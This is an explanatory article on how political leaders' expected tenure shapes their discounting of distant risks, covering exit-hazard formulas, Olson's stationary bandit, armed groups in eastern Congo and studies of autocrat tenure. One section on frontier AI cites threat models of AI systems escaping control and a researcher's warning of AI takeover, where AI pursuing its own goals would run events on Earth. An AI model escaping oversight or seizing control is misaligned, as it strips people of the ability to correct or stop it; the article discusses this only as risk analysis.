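# Leaders' time horizons, term limits and the discounting of long-run technological risk

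## How expected time in office affects a leader's view of distant danger

A political leader's time horizon is how far ahead that leader looks when weighing the consequences of a decision. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied it in connection with taxes, debt and investment, but the same reasoning applies to dangers that may arrive years from now or never, such as floods, pandemics and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Precautions against these dangers immediately take money from other programmes or slow down a technology that voters and generals want, while the harm they prevent may come when somebody else holds the office. A leader who expects to leave soon therefore has a reason to delay precautions, while one who expects to stay has a reason to take them but may also care about little except staying in office.

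In a passage that *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner wrote that politicians with limited terms are "likely to discount low risk disaster possibilities steeply", because a disaster that strikes after their careers end cannot hurt those careers. Taking precautions, however, can hurt their careers now. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) models an incumbent whose country faces a possible natural disaster. Voters will remove her at the next election if disaster strikes, but they may also remove her for measures that they later judge wasteful. After California's wildfires of 2019, for example, the public demanded to know why the state had made so little use of controlled burns. If the state had burned aggressively and no wildfires had followed, the same public might have complained about the expense.

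### Exit hazard and the discounting formula

The exit hazard is the chance that a leader loses office by any route in a given year. Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, gives examples of these routes: George H. W. Bush lost an election, Margaret Thatcher lost the support of her cabinet, Suharto resigned, a coup removed Chatichai Choonhavan in Thailand and a popular revolt removed Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania. Burke leaves out natural death and removal by a foreign state, but both belong in the hazard for a leader looking ahead.

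Leaders can affect how long they stay in office. A term limit sets a date by which they must leave, but some presidents get rid of the limit. The democracy monitor Freedom House (2026) counts six who cleared the way to a longer stay in 2025 alone, in Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau. Burke found that faster economic growth also made leaders more likely to keep their jobs, in democracies and autocracies alike. The study covered 160 countries between 1963 and 2001 and used commodity prices, trading partners' incomes and the weather to isolate changes in growth that the leaders had not caused. A precaution that slows the economy can therefore shorten a leader's time in office.

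Now suppose that a leader will gain or lose something in t years, but only if still in office then. Write h for the exit hazard. Write δ for the discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the leader gives to a payoff one year later relative to the same payoff now, leaving aside any doubt about staying in office. To be in office after t years the leader has to get through the first year, with probability 1 − h, then the second, and so on, which makes the chance of lasting the whole time (1 − h)ᵗ. Ordinary impatience shrinks the payoff by a further δᵗ. Multiplying the two gives the weight today:

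weight = [δ × (1 − h)]ᵗ

Growiec and Prettner (2025) derive the same expression for mortality in *The Paradox of Doom*. A selfish person who has no impatience but faces a constant yearly chance of death will still discount the future exponentially, because they may not live to enjoy it. For a leader, loss of office takes the place of death.

Setting δ to 1 removes pure impatience and leaves only the effect of tenure. The weights on a loss that the leader would feel only while in office are then as follows.

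| Years until the loss | Exit hazard 5% a year | Exit hazard 20% a year | Certain to leave in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | 0% |

The more secure leader gives a loss ten years away more than five times as much weight as the less secure leader does, and the leader with a fixed departure date gives it none. Adding impatience lowers the other two leaders' weights. Growiec and Prettner put the discount rate in macroeconomic models at around 5% a year. At that rate (δ = 0.95), the 60% in the table falls to about 36% and the 11% to about 6%.

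These hazards are within the range of real cases. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* compares leaders who entered by a coup with incumbents who unlawfully extended their own rule (an autocoup). Coup leaders lasted about 5.4 years on average, and autocoup leaders lasted about 10.8 years after the autocoup. If the hazard is constant, average tenure is one divided by the hazard, so these averages imply yearly hazards of roughly 19% and 9%. The corresponding weights on a loss ten years away are 13% and 38%.

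Assuming a constant hazard of removal simplifies the calculation, but it is probably wrong for many rulers. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2025), in *Political Life Cycles*, argue that the hazard falls as a leader settles in. The people who put a new leader in power have good reason to fear that the leader will soon replace them. Over time the leader learns whom to trust and drops the rest. Those who remain defend the leader because they can expect to keep their rewards. A ruler who faces a 20% annual hazard for three years and 5% thereafter gives a loss ten years away a weight of about 36%, compared with 11% under a constant 20% hazard. Assuming a constant hazard may therefore overstate how short-sighted a new ruler has reason to be.

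The formula also assumes that nobody who leaves office returns, but parties do. In the growth model of *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011), incumbents give too little weight to the near future, but their extra impatience fades as the horizon lengthens. A party that may lose power and regain it has about the same chance of governing in year 30 as in year 31, so it has no special reason to prefer one to the other. The formula therefore exaggerates how much a party that alternates in government neglects the distant future. It fits a single ruler, or a president whom the constitution permanently bars from returning, much better.

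### What a leader would lose in or out of office

The zeros in the table depend on one assumption, that the loss touches the leader only as an office-holder. Former leaders still have lives, families and reputations. A personal stake is what a leader would lose in a catastrophe whether or not still in office. Let A be the part of the loss that falls on the leader only in office, and B the personal stake. The expected loss, seen from today, becomes:

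δᵗ × [(1 − h)ᵗ × A + B]

A leader may want to prevent a disaster because it would hurt them politically while they are in office, and because they care about the harm whether or not they are still in office. For a leader who will be gone in two years, only the second reason applies to any later disaster. If that second concern is strong, expected time in office has little effect on how seriously the leader takes distant danger.

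There is good evidence that politicians respond to risks to their own children. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares how US legislators with draft-age sons and those with daughters of the same age voted on conscription in Congress between 1917 and 1974. Whether a child is a boy or a girl is chance, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, when average support was 58%. Their opposition fell once their sons were too old to be drafted. The average legislator was 12.7 points more likely to support conscription a year after the youngest son passed the age limit than a year before. This suggests that they were responding to the danger to their sons rather than to a greater knowledge of war, which would have lasted beyond the age limit.

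That result supports the idea of a personal stake, but the danger in these votes was close and concerned one identifiable person. A catastrophe that might kill everyone is vaguer, and a leader who doubts that it will happen will put B near zero.

For those who do take existential risk from AI seriously, the selfish case for precaution is strong. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates it for an average American who cares nothing for future generations. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones estimates how much to spend by multiplying three things: how far spending lowers the risk, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining years. With cautious values for each (an elasticity of 0.01,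 a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption), the answer is about 1.8% of GDP. His fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. The exceptions are mainly scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

A head of government who would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else shares this motive, even in the last month of a final term. But Jones's citizen weighs consumption against survival, while a leader also weighs votes, allies and the next election.

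Age also affects the personal stake. An old leader may not expect to be alive when the damage comes, so the yearly chance of death discounts that part of B just as the exit hazard discounts A. Concern for descendants counteracts this. Growiec and Prettner show that for someone who values a family line of constant size as a whole, individual mortality drops out of the discount factor, because each generation replaces the last. Only the risk of human extinction remains, since having more children doesn't protect against it.

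They conclude that people who come to believe extinction is likely should become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in anything long-term, including prevention. They make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk. Jones's argument falls under this exception because spending reduces the risk in his model. The exception does not cover a fatalistic leader, who accepts the danger but thinks nothing will help.

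### Tenure, exposure and timing

How long a leader expects to rule, how much of the damage that leader would bear, and when the damage arrives can each vary independently, though arguments about short-sighted leaders often treat them as one. A president for life who keeps family and fortune abroad would suffer little from a poisoned river at home, while a prime minister who resigns next month could suffer more because their grandchildren live beside it. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) linked tenure to exposure, arguing that a secure autocrat gains from the whole country's output, while one who expects a brief tenure does better to confiscate. His argument concerns taxable wealth and need not hold for every kind of harm. The timing of a technological danger, unlike that of a flood, may depend on whether governments race to develop the technology or wait.

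A ruler who expects a long tenure gives distant harm more weight but also has more to lose by acting against it. A ruler with a 5% chance of losing office each year can expect about twenty more years in power, and one with a 20% chance about five. If a precaution raises the chance of losing office this year by one percentage point, perhaps because it slows growth, it shortens the first ruler's expected time in office by about a fifth of a year and the second's by about a twentieth. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the harm and how much the precaution raises the risk of losing office, so we cannot predict from expected tenure alone whether a leader will be careful.

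### Frontier AI and the date of the danger

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four routes to disaster: AI systems that escape control, malicious or careless people who use AI to build weapons, war between great powers over AI, and the permanent entrenchment of a harmful order such as a global dictatorship. The last is the only one that a ruler might want. It falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk unless it involves mass death, because some humans would remain in control.

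Barnett and Scher expected systems capable of catastrophe within "years or decades", possibly in the 2020s. Some researchers now give much shorter timelines. Paul Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings, later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. He gave that year's Hinton Lectures, listed for 9–11 November in Toronto (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run events on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He put the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development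 continues as fast as possible. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosts the series, told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Informed opinion varies widely. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

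Tenure matters more the further away the loss is. A leader with a 5% exit hazard gives a loss ten years away more than five times the weight that a leader with a 20% hazard does. The ratio is about 1.7 for a loss three years away and 1.2 for one year. Even a leader with two years left would face much of the danger while still in office. If Christiano's coin flip reflected the same risk every year, the chance of a takeover within two years would be about 37%. He places much of the risk later than the first year, so the figure on his view may be lower, but it is still far from zero. For a leader who thinks the danger is decades away or imaginary, the bottom rows of the table apply. Growiec and Prettner point out that such a calculation depends on the hazard a person believes in, whatever the real hazard may be.

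## Olson's stationary bandit and the armed groups of eastern Congo

The best-known reason to expect secure rulers to look further ahead comes from Olson's argument about theft. He found the idea while reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was noted for using his army against bandits. Warlords like Feng taxed their subjects heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson wanted to know why people would prefer a thief who stayed to thieves who soon left.

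### From plunder to taxation

A roving bandit takes everything he can, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. Farmers who expect this grow little, and soon there is little to steal. But a bandit who seizes a territory and keeps rivals out can take part of the harvest every year. He also gains from preventing murder and theft by others, since the victims are his taxpayers. Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit. He thought that most governments of large populations began this way rather than by agreement, because in a population of a million, anyone who works for public order gets only about a millionth of the benefit of their work.

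A stationary bandit has an encompassing interest in his territory, meaning a stake so large that he bears much of any damage done to it. The size of the stake depends on his tax rate. Suppose that an untaxed economy would produce $100 million a year, and that each percentage point of tax reduces output by $1 million. A 40% tax leaves output of $60 million and raises $24 million. A 60% tax also raises $24 million, but leaves output of only $40 million. Revenue peaks at $25 million with a 50% tax, so a ruler who cares only about revenue stops there. In general, he stops raising the tax rate t when the last dollar of tax lowers national income by 1/t dollars, because his share of that loss is one dollar and cancels the gain.

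The same share determines how much he spends on public goods such as roads and courts. A ruler who receives half of any increase in income keeps spending until the last dollar adds $2 to national income (again 1/t). The country would gain from further spending, until the last dollar added $1. If a $10 million road adds $25 million to income, the ruler collects $12.5 million and builds it. If a $10 million canal would add $15 million, he would collect only $7.5 million, so he doesn't build it, and the country misses a net gain of $5 million.

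McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, formalized the argument and compared the autocrat with an equally selfish democratic majority. People in the majority also earn wages and profits, so a shrinking economy costs them more than lost tax revenue. In an example of Olson's, a majority earns three-fifths of national income in the market and transfers another fifth to itself, so its stake is four-fifths. It would build the canal because its share of the gain is $12 million. McGuire and Olson proved that a selfish majority that earns market income always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If its share of market income is large enough, it redistributes nothing and provides the ideal level of public goods.

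In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado objects that real democracies have larger governments. Using data on 162 countries, he estimates that a fully democratic state of average wealth would spend about 37.5% of GDP, and a fully autocratic one about 24.5%. This fits the theory poorly, though total spending includes the public goods that a majority should want more of. Olson also warned that democracies do not necessarily redistribute less, because narrow interest groups often decide policy. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income has reason to keep pushing for transfers until they cost society a hundred times what the members gain.

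### Short tenures, successions and courts

The argument so far assumes that the bandit expects to stay. McGuire and Olson's model covers a single period, so the claim about tenure rests on Olson's earlier, less formal reasoning. He argued that a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he will collect on it before he leaves.

A ruler might choose between seizing a mine worth $100 million and taxing it at $10 million a year. A coup leader with the average tenure of 5.4 years would collect about $54 million in tax, so he would gain more by seizing the mine. An autocoup leader with the average tenure of 10.8 years would collect $108 million, just enough to make taxing it the better choice. But at a discount rate of 5% a year, that tax is worth only about $82 million today, so he would also gain more by seizing the mine. Rulers who expect short tenures have similar reasons to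 default on debts and print money. Olson wrote that an autocrat with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again.

An autocrat can promise not to confiscate investors' property, but no court can hold him to it. Once they have built a mine, he has a motive to break the promise that persuaded them to build it. Economists call this time inconsistency, the tendency to abandon a plan even though it was the best one when made. Investors who foresee this build fewer mines, even under a ruler who means to keep his word.

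Olson also thought that patient autocratic rule rarely outlasts the autocrat. Absolute rulers cannot allow any body strong enough to install a successor, because it could also remove them, so their successions are uncertain. Hereditary monarchy partly solves the problem, because a king who cares about his heir looks beyond his own death. Subjects therefore had a selfish reason to wish the king a long life and to accept his son, even though the son was almost never the most talented candidate. Even so, Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property. He wrote that fast growth under a capable dictator lasts for one or two reigns.

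Democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats, and Olson accepted that democracies lose efficiency as a result. His case for democracy depends on the courts. A government that leaves office after losing an election is already obeying the law against its own interest, and the same courts and habit of obeying the law protect property and contracts. People in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which would make little sense if their rights depended on the current president's time horizon. This explains why private investors can plan for the long term even when leaders do not. It gives less reason to expect public precautions, because officeholders still have to decide to fund them.

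### Coltan, gold and taxation in eastern Congo

Since the 1990s the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has lost direct control of large parts of the east. Militias, foreign-linked rebels and army units acting for their own profit have plundered some villages and governed others. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) used price changes for two minerals to find out when armed groups settle and collect taxes.

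Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks that anyone at a roadblock can see. A gold miner may find only a few grams a day and can hide them, sometimes by swallowing them. If armed groups settle where they can collect tax, a higher coltan price should draw them to the mines, and a higher gold price to the villages where miners' families live and spend their money.

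The prices of coltan and gold both rose for reasons that had little to do with Congolese armed groups. In 2000 Sony announced that its PlayStation 2, which used coltan, would go on sale for Christmas. Speculation pushed the daily price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset, and by 2012 it had reached up to six times its earlier price.

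A team of ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village, trained local elders and miners to compile its history, interviewed six to eight households privately and compared the accounts. Sánchez de la Sierra then compared places with and without each mineral as its US price rose or fell. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the yearly chance of each outcome when the price rises about 2.7-fold (one unit on a logarithmic scale).

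| Armed actors… | Coltan price | Gold price |
|---|---|---|
| tax output leaving the mine | +6 | no clear effect |
| hold a monopoly of violence at the mine | +7 | no clear effect |
| provide security at the mine | +6 | no clear effect |
| hold a monopoly of violence in the village | no clear effect | +12 |
| provide security in the village | no clear effect | +15 |

On these estimates, a sixfold rise in the gold price would raise both village figures by more than 20 points. The pattern fits Olson's account well, since protection appeared where armed groups could collect revenue, though they often had to fight for those places first. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. When the coltan price collapsed, the groups did not leave at once. Traders thought the fall was temporary and stockpiled ore, and coltan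 mines took three to six years to return to the level of other areas.

A stationary bandit's stake in a village's output evidently did not always benefit the villagers. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Welfare was higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation under a militia and about a third under army units. Groups tied to foreign interests brought no clear improvement, although they too taxed and provided security.

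These results rely on memories of events from up to about 20 years earlier, and they test only part of Olson's argument. A richer mine is worth holding for longer, but it also attracts rivals who may drive the holder out. The price rises therefore changed both what groups could tax and how long they could expect to tax it, possibly in opposite directions.

### What the rebels did when they could no longer tax

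A military operation in 2009 provided a more direct test. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied villages in South Kivu that the FDLR, a Hutu-led rebel group, had ruled since about 2005. The group collected a poll tax in 94% of these villages and ran courts. Households paid the group about $65 a year on average. In a given year, about 6% of the villages were attacked by any armed group, half the rate elsewhere. Meanwhile, the FDLR raided villages it did not control.

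In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched an operation called Kimia II with about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 rebels. Congo's government had agreed to it as a concession to Rwanda over fighting in another province, not in response to conditions in these villages. By December the rebels had retreated, without a fight, to camps in the nearby forest, where they could no longer tax the villages but could still reach them at night.

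The yearly chance that the FDLR would attack a village it had formerly taxed rose by 24 percentage points from a base of 7%, and the increase lasted four to five years. Pillage accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase, but kidnapping and rape also rose. One villager explained that when armed men do not hold a place for long, "there is nothing for them to save."

There is only weak evidence for revenge, the obvious alternative explanation. Richer households were more likely to be attacked, but those with links to officials, rival fighters or village chiefs were not clearly so. The rebels avoided villages where the army was present, and attacks by other armed groups did not increase. The amounts stolen also fit Olson's account of why bandits settle. An average raid took goods worth about $20 per household, less than a third of what the same household had paid in a year's tax.

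*On the Ends of the State*, an earlier version of the work by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concluded that armed actors refrain from arbitrary theft "if, and only if" they can count on stealing securely over a long period. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Kimia II ended the rebels' taxation altogether, so the comparison is between groups that could tax and groups that could not. It cannot show how a ruler who expects five more years differs from one who expects twenty. The rebels had also lost their main income and may have raided partly out of need. The operation cut short their hold on particular villages, but many of them stayed in the same armed group. Olson had allowed for this in a note, writing that an autocrat who may lose a territory takes a shorter view of it even if he expects to keep ruling elsewhere.

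### Rulers with reason to fear development

Olson's secure ruler invests because he will collect the returns. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, argues that the same investment can help his opponents. Roads, for instance, make it easier for people to organise against him. In Robinson's model two groups compete for power, and the one in office takes a share s of national output. Public investment raises output but also raises the chance that the other group takes over. When the share is large enough for the other group to want power, the rulers invest until

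s × M = 1 + δ × r × D

Here M is the extra national income from the last dollar invested, r is how much that dollar raises the chance of losing power, D is how much better it is to be in power than out of it, and δ is again the discount factor. Without the last term, this is Olson's rule for public goods. The $10 million road in the earlier example earned the ruler a profit of $2.5 million. If it also raises his chance of losing power by one percentage point, and holding power is worth $500 million to him, the road costs him a further $5 million (ignoring discounting), and he will not build it.

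A larger share of output now has opposite effects on investment, because the ruler gains more from each road but also has more to lose if he falls. Mineral wealth discourages investment because it raises the value of office without making roads more productive. A more patient ruler, with a higher δ, invests less in this model because the benefits of investment arrive at once and the danger of losing power comes later. This result depends heavily on the assumption that public investment lasts for a single period, although most roads last longer.

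Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, drops this assumption and still finds a case where looking further ahead leads to less development. His dictator lives off taxes and can spend some of them on infrastructure, which wears out gradually. Infrastructure creates skilled jobs, and parents pay for education so that their children can compete for them. Educated people are more likely to hold democratic values, which make it easier for them to join a revolt. The dictator therefore invests while the country is poor and the danger is small, then cuts back as the middle class grows.

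Park varies how many periods ahead the dictator looks. Among dictators who look at least two periods ahead, each additional period causes the economy to settle at a lower level of development. A dictator who looks only one period ahead ignores the later value of what he builds, and may invest even less than the others. Park allows that Olson could be right about such rulers.

If Park's model is read literally, that exception could cover most real rulers, and Olson's view would survive for them. Citizens in the model live for two periods, one as children in education and one as working parents, so a period is roughly a generation, and a dictator who looks one period ahead is already planning for decades. Park reads his own model more loosely. He points to the South Korean dictator Park Chung-hee, whose government performed well in its early years and worse after he changed the constitution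 in 1972 to secure his long-term rule. He also suggests that Xi Jinping's longer stay in office may lower China's development. One example and one forecast are weak evidence, and many other things changed in South Korea after 1972.

Both objections assume that development endangers the ruler, and rulers who fear this can also turn against new technology. Burke's finding that faster growth helps leaders keep their jobs seems to contradict this assumption, but they may both be true. Burke measured how growth affected the leaders in office at the time, while the threat Park describes builds up as a generation goes through school. If so, a ruler who expects to leave within a few years gets the political benefit of growth with little of the danger, and only a ruler who plans to stay has to worry about the middle class.

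### A tax base and a rare disaster

Some of Olson's reasoning applies to disasters. Suppose a valley pays a ruler $10 million a year in tax, and each year there is a 1% chance that a dam above it fails and ends that income for good. Strengthening the dam would cost $5 million. A ruler with a 20% yearly chance of losing office would save only about $2 million in expected tax by strengthening it, so he doesn't. If his yearly chance of losing office were 5%, he would save about $32 million, so he would pay for the work.

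The ruler still has to believe that the 1% annual risk is real. The FDLR could see every year what its villages paid, and a bandit who taxes too heavily or lets rivals in soon sees his takings fall. But a ruler who neglects the dam for twenty years has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. His revenue would then be the same as if neglecting the dam had been safe, and he would have saved the $5 million.

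The ruler also has an interest only in what he can tax. If the valley's people are poor and he lives off a gold mine in the hills, the dam is worth almost nothing to him, however many people live below it. A secure ruler's encompassing interest makes him protect his taxpayers, but it also gives him a reason to let a new industry grow if it pays well every year, even if it carries a small chance of catastrophe.

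## What long-serving autocrats have done with their time

Armed groups in eastern Congo taxed the places they could hold and raided the others. It is harder to tell whether a national ruler who expects twenty more years in power governs better than one who expects five. Researchers can't observe what rulers expect, so they have mostly counted the years already served, and their results conflict. Property seems somewhat safer under autocrats who have survived their first years, but growth and public services tend to get worse as reigns lengthen.

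### Coup risk and property rights

Olson helped to test his own theory in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). The team used an autocrat's past tenure as a stand-in for his expected tenure, and justified this with the record of coups between 1948 and 1982. The chance of a coup attempt, successful or not, was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in the second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth.

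Their explanation is that an army officer obeys the ruler if he expects the other officers to obey. Under a new ruler nobody knows what the others will do, but each year of obedience makes the next more likely. Because the danger falls fastest at the start, they used the logarithm of tenure, which treats the step from year 2 to year 10 as equal to the step from year 10 to year 50. They worried less about old age because even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than another five years, and a coup was the greater threat to most autocrats.

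They then compared tenure with six measures of how safe property and contracts were, using data from 1969 to 1990. Two were risk indices that firms sold to foreign investors, and a third was bankers' rating of the risk that a government would default. The others were inflation, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks, which is lower when people fear confiscation and prefer to hold cash.

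When Clague and colleagues compared countries with one another, longer-serving autocrats did better on all six measures, though the link was statistically clear for only three. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the link was clear for five. The table gives predictions from the first comparison for a country with an income of $2,500 per head in 1980.

| Measure | Autocrat, year 2 | Autocrat, year 25 | Democracy, year 2 | Democracy, year 25 |
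|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor risk index (0–50, higher is safer) | 16.7 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 19.7 |
| Second investor risk index (0–16) | 7.4 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Bankers' credit rating (0–100) | 37.7 | 43.9 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Share of money held in banks | 73% | 75% | 77% | 81% |

The gains under autocrats are modest. In the within-country comparisons, moving from an autocrat's 2nd year in power to the 25th adds even less to the 50-point index (about 1.3 points) and the credit rating (1.4 points), but somewhat more to the second investor index (about 1.5 points) and the share of money held in banks (about 3 percentage points). In the table, the two investor indices start very low in new democracies and improve much more as a democracy ages.

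A democratic leader's own time in office mattered less. Within countries, only one of the six measures clearly improved as a president or prime minister stayed longer. This fits Olson's view that courts protect property in a democracy whoever is in office. It also counts against the suspicion that leaders simply last longer when their policies are good, since voters should reward good policy at least as readily as generals do. But in the comparison across countries, tenure had similar effects for autocrats and elected leaders.

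### Long reigns and worsening government

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. They found that the longer a ruler had been in office, the slower the economic growth, the higher the inflation and the weaker the democratic institutions. The effect was strongest in young states and under single-party rule.

Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast, Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe came to power between 1960 and 1980. Most of their countries did rather well in the early years, but income per head later fell steeply in all four. Oil helped Libya recover, but its income per head in 2008 was still only a third of its mid-1960s level.

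Papaioannou and van Zanden first offered two explanations. One was that a dictator's horizon shrinks as his reign goes on, so that a stationary bandit turns back into a roving one. The other was that frightened advisers hide bad news from him. Knowing this, he trusts nobody and has little reliable information for his decisions. The published version, *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden 2014), kept the information problem but replaced the shrinking horizon with a "winner effect", meaning that holding power changes a dictator's personality.

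The choice between these explanations matters for Olson's theory. If the horizon shrinks, the theory survives, and years served are a bad measure of patience late in a reign. But a misinformed ruler may be as patient as ever and still govern badly. Advisers who hide a recession from him are unlikely to warn him about a danger twenty years away. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau found that growth deteriorates as autocratic leaders age, which gives some support to the shrinking horizon (summarised in Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025, *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*).

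Using data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, Melnick and colleagues found that government gets worse the longer a leader stays in office, in democracies as well as autocracies. They think this happens because leaders become more secure. In their account, a ruler provides public goods to prevent coups and revolts, rather than to increase his tax revenue as Olson argued, so he can cut back once his supporters are loyal and the public is afraid to rebel.

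The decline Melnick and colleagues measured is small. Between a leader's first and tenth years, equal access to public services falls by about a tenth of a standard deviation and freedom of assembly by about a fifth. Political institutions matter more. A government that depends on a broad group of supporters scores about two-fifths of a standard deviation higher on public services than one that depends on a narrow group. When they compared each leader only with that leader's own earlier record, the loss of free assembly and the rise in torture remained statistically clear, but the fall in public services did not. Spending on health, education and defence showed no clear change either.

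*The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?* (Nyrup, 2020) uses a new dataset of cabinet members to follow individual autocrats over time. Economic outcomes under the same dictator were better when a strong ruling elite or an organised civil society could constrain him, and worse as he became more powerful. Infant mortality and school enrolment improved only when civil society was strong. Kyrgyzstan's government, for example, spent more on health care and education after the Tulip Revolution, even though the country did not become a democracy. Nyrup also found that a severe recession endangered only constrained autocrats. An autocrat whom nobody can remove may therefore have a longer time horizon but less reason to use it for the public's benefit.

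These results do not necessarily contradict those of Clague and colleagues, who measure tenure on a logarithmic scale. That scale gives most weight to the early years, when a new ruler is getting past the greatest danger of a coup. He may stop seizing property once that danger has passed but still let schools, clinics and the wider economy decline over the next twenty years.

### Heirs, parties and rulers who expect to lose power

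Olson expected hereditary rulers to be more patient than other autocrats. Besley and Reynal-Querol tested this in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017), using data on leaders from 1874 to 2004. Growth was higher under hereditary leaders, but only where constraints on the executive were weak. This makes sense if a ruler's own horizon matters most when no court or parliament can stop him.

The evidence is thinner than the long period suggests, because hereditary leaders make up only 6.4% of the sample on the main definition. Hereditary rule was also more likely to end when growth was poor, which may partly explain why the dynasties that lasted look better. Studies of monarchies as a group disagree about how well they govern. Monarchies protect property relatively well for dictatorships, but Chang and Golden, whose work Papaioannou and van Zanden cite, found them more prone to corruption than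 military or single-party regimes.

A party can also look further ahead than its leader. In a second set of tests, Clague and colleagues kept the count of years in power running when it passed peacefully within the same party or family. On most measures, secure property was more closely linked to the group's time in power than to the individual's. They point to Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), where each president served a single six-year term but the party establishment had a far longer horizon. Such a party can also promise a leader a safe retirement if he is deposed, which gives him less reason to plunder while in office.

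The prospect of losing power may make a ruler more careful. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2013) argue in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* that rulers who own businesses and expect to lose office want courts that will protect those businesses afterwards.

Suppose a ruling family owns 40% of a country's businesses, which together earn $100 million a year. If the courts protect everyone's property next year, the family earns $40 million whether or not it is still in power. Without the courts, whoever rules takes the whole $100 million. A family with an 80% chance of keeping power expects $80 million without the courts, so it prefers not to have them. If its chance is only 30%, it expects $30 million and prefers the courts. A family that dislikes risk would also want the courts at some chances above the break-even point of 40%, because without them it could end up with nothing.

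The family's businesses give it a personal stake, since it can lose them whether or not it is in office. The argument works only if the next government can't abolish the courts, and it doesn't apply to a ruler who has moved his money abroad. Polishchuk and Syunyaev report that data from many countries support their prediction that turnover and ownership together make property safer. They also cite Besley and Ghatak, who found that regimes with longer tenure tend to have less secure property rights, the opposite of what Clague and colleagues found.

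### Democracies and autocracies over six decades

Millemaci and colleagues asked more broadly whether autocracies have served their citizens' long-term interests as well as democracies have. They used data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019, averaged over each decade. Since nobody can observe a government's motives, they inferred what they call "long-term benevolence" from six ratings by Varieties of Democracy, a research project that measures political systems.

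Three of the ratings cover whether political elites give reasons for important policy changes, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The other three cover whether spending goes to public goods rather than favoured groups, and whether everyone has access to good basic education and health care. Millemaci and colleagues combined the six with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures as much of their variation as possible. The weights were roughly equal, and the index captured about two-thirds of the variation. Increases in a country's score tended to precede increases in public investment, which suggests the index measures something real.

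The table shows how far stable democracies scored above all other countries, in standard deviations of the index. The controls include religion, legal origin, geography and population density. The bottom row uses LASSO, a statistical method that selects which controls to keep.

| Estimate | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
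| With controls | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
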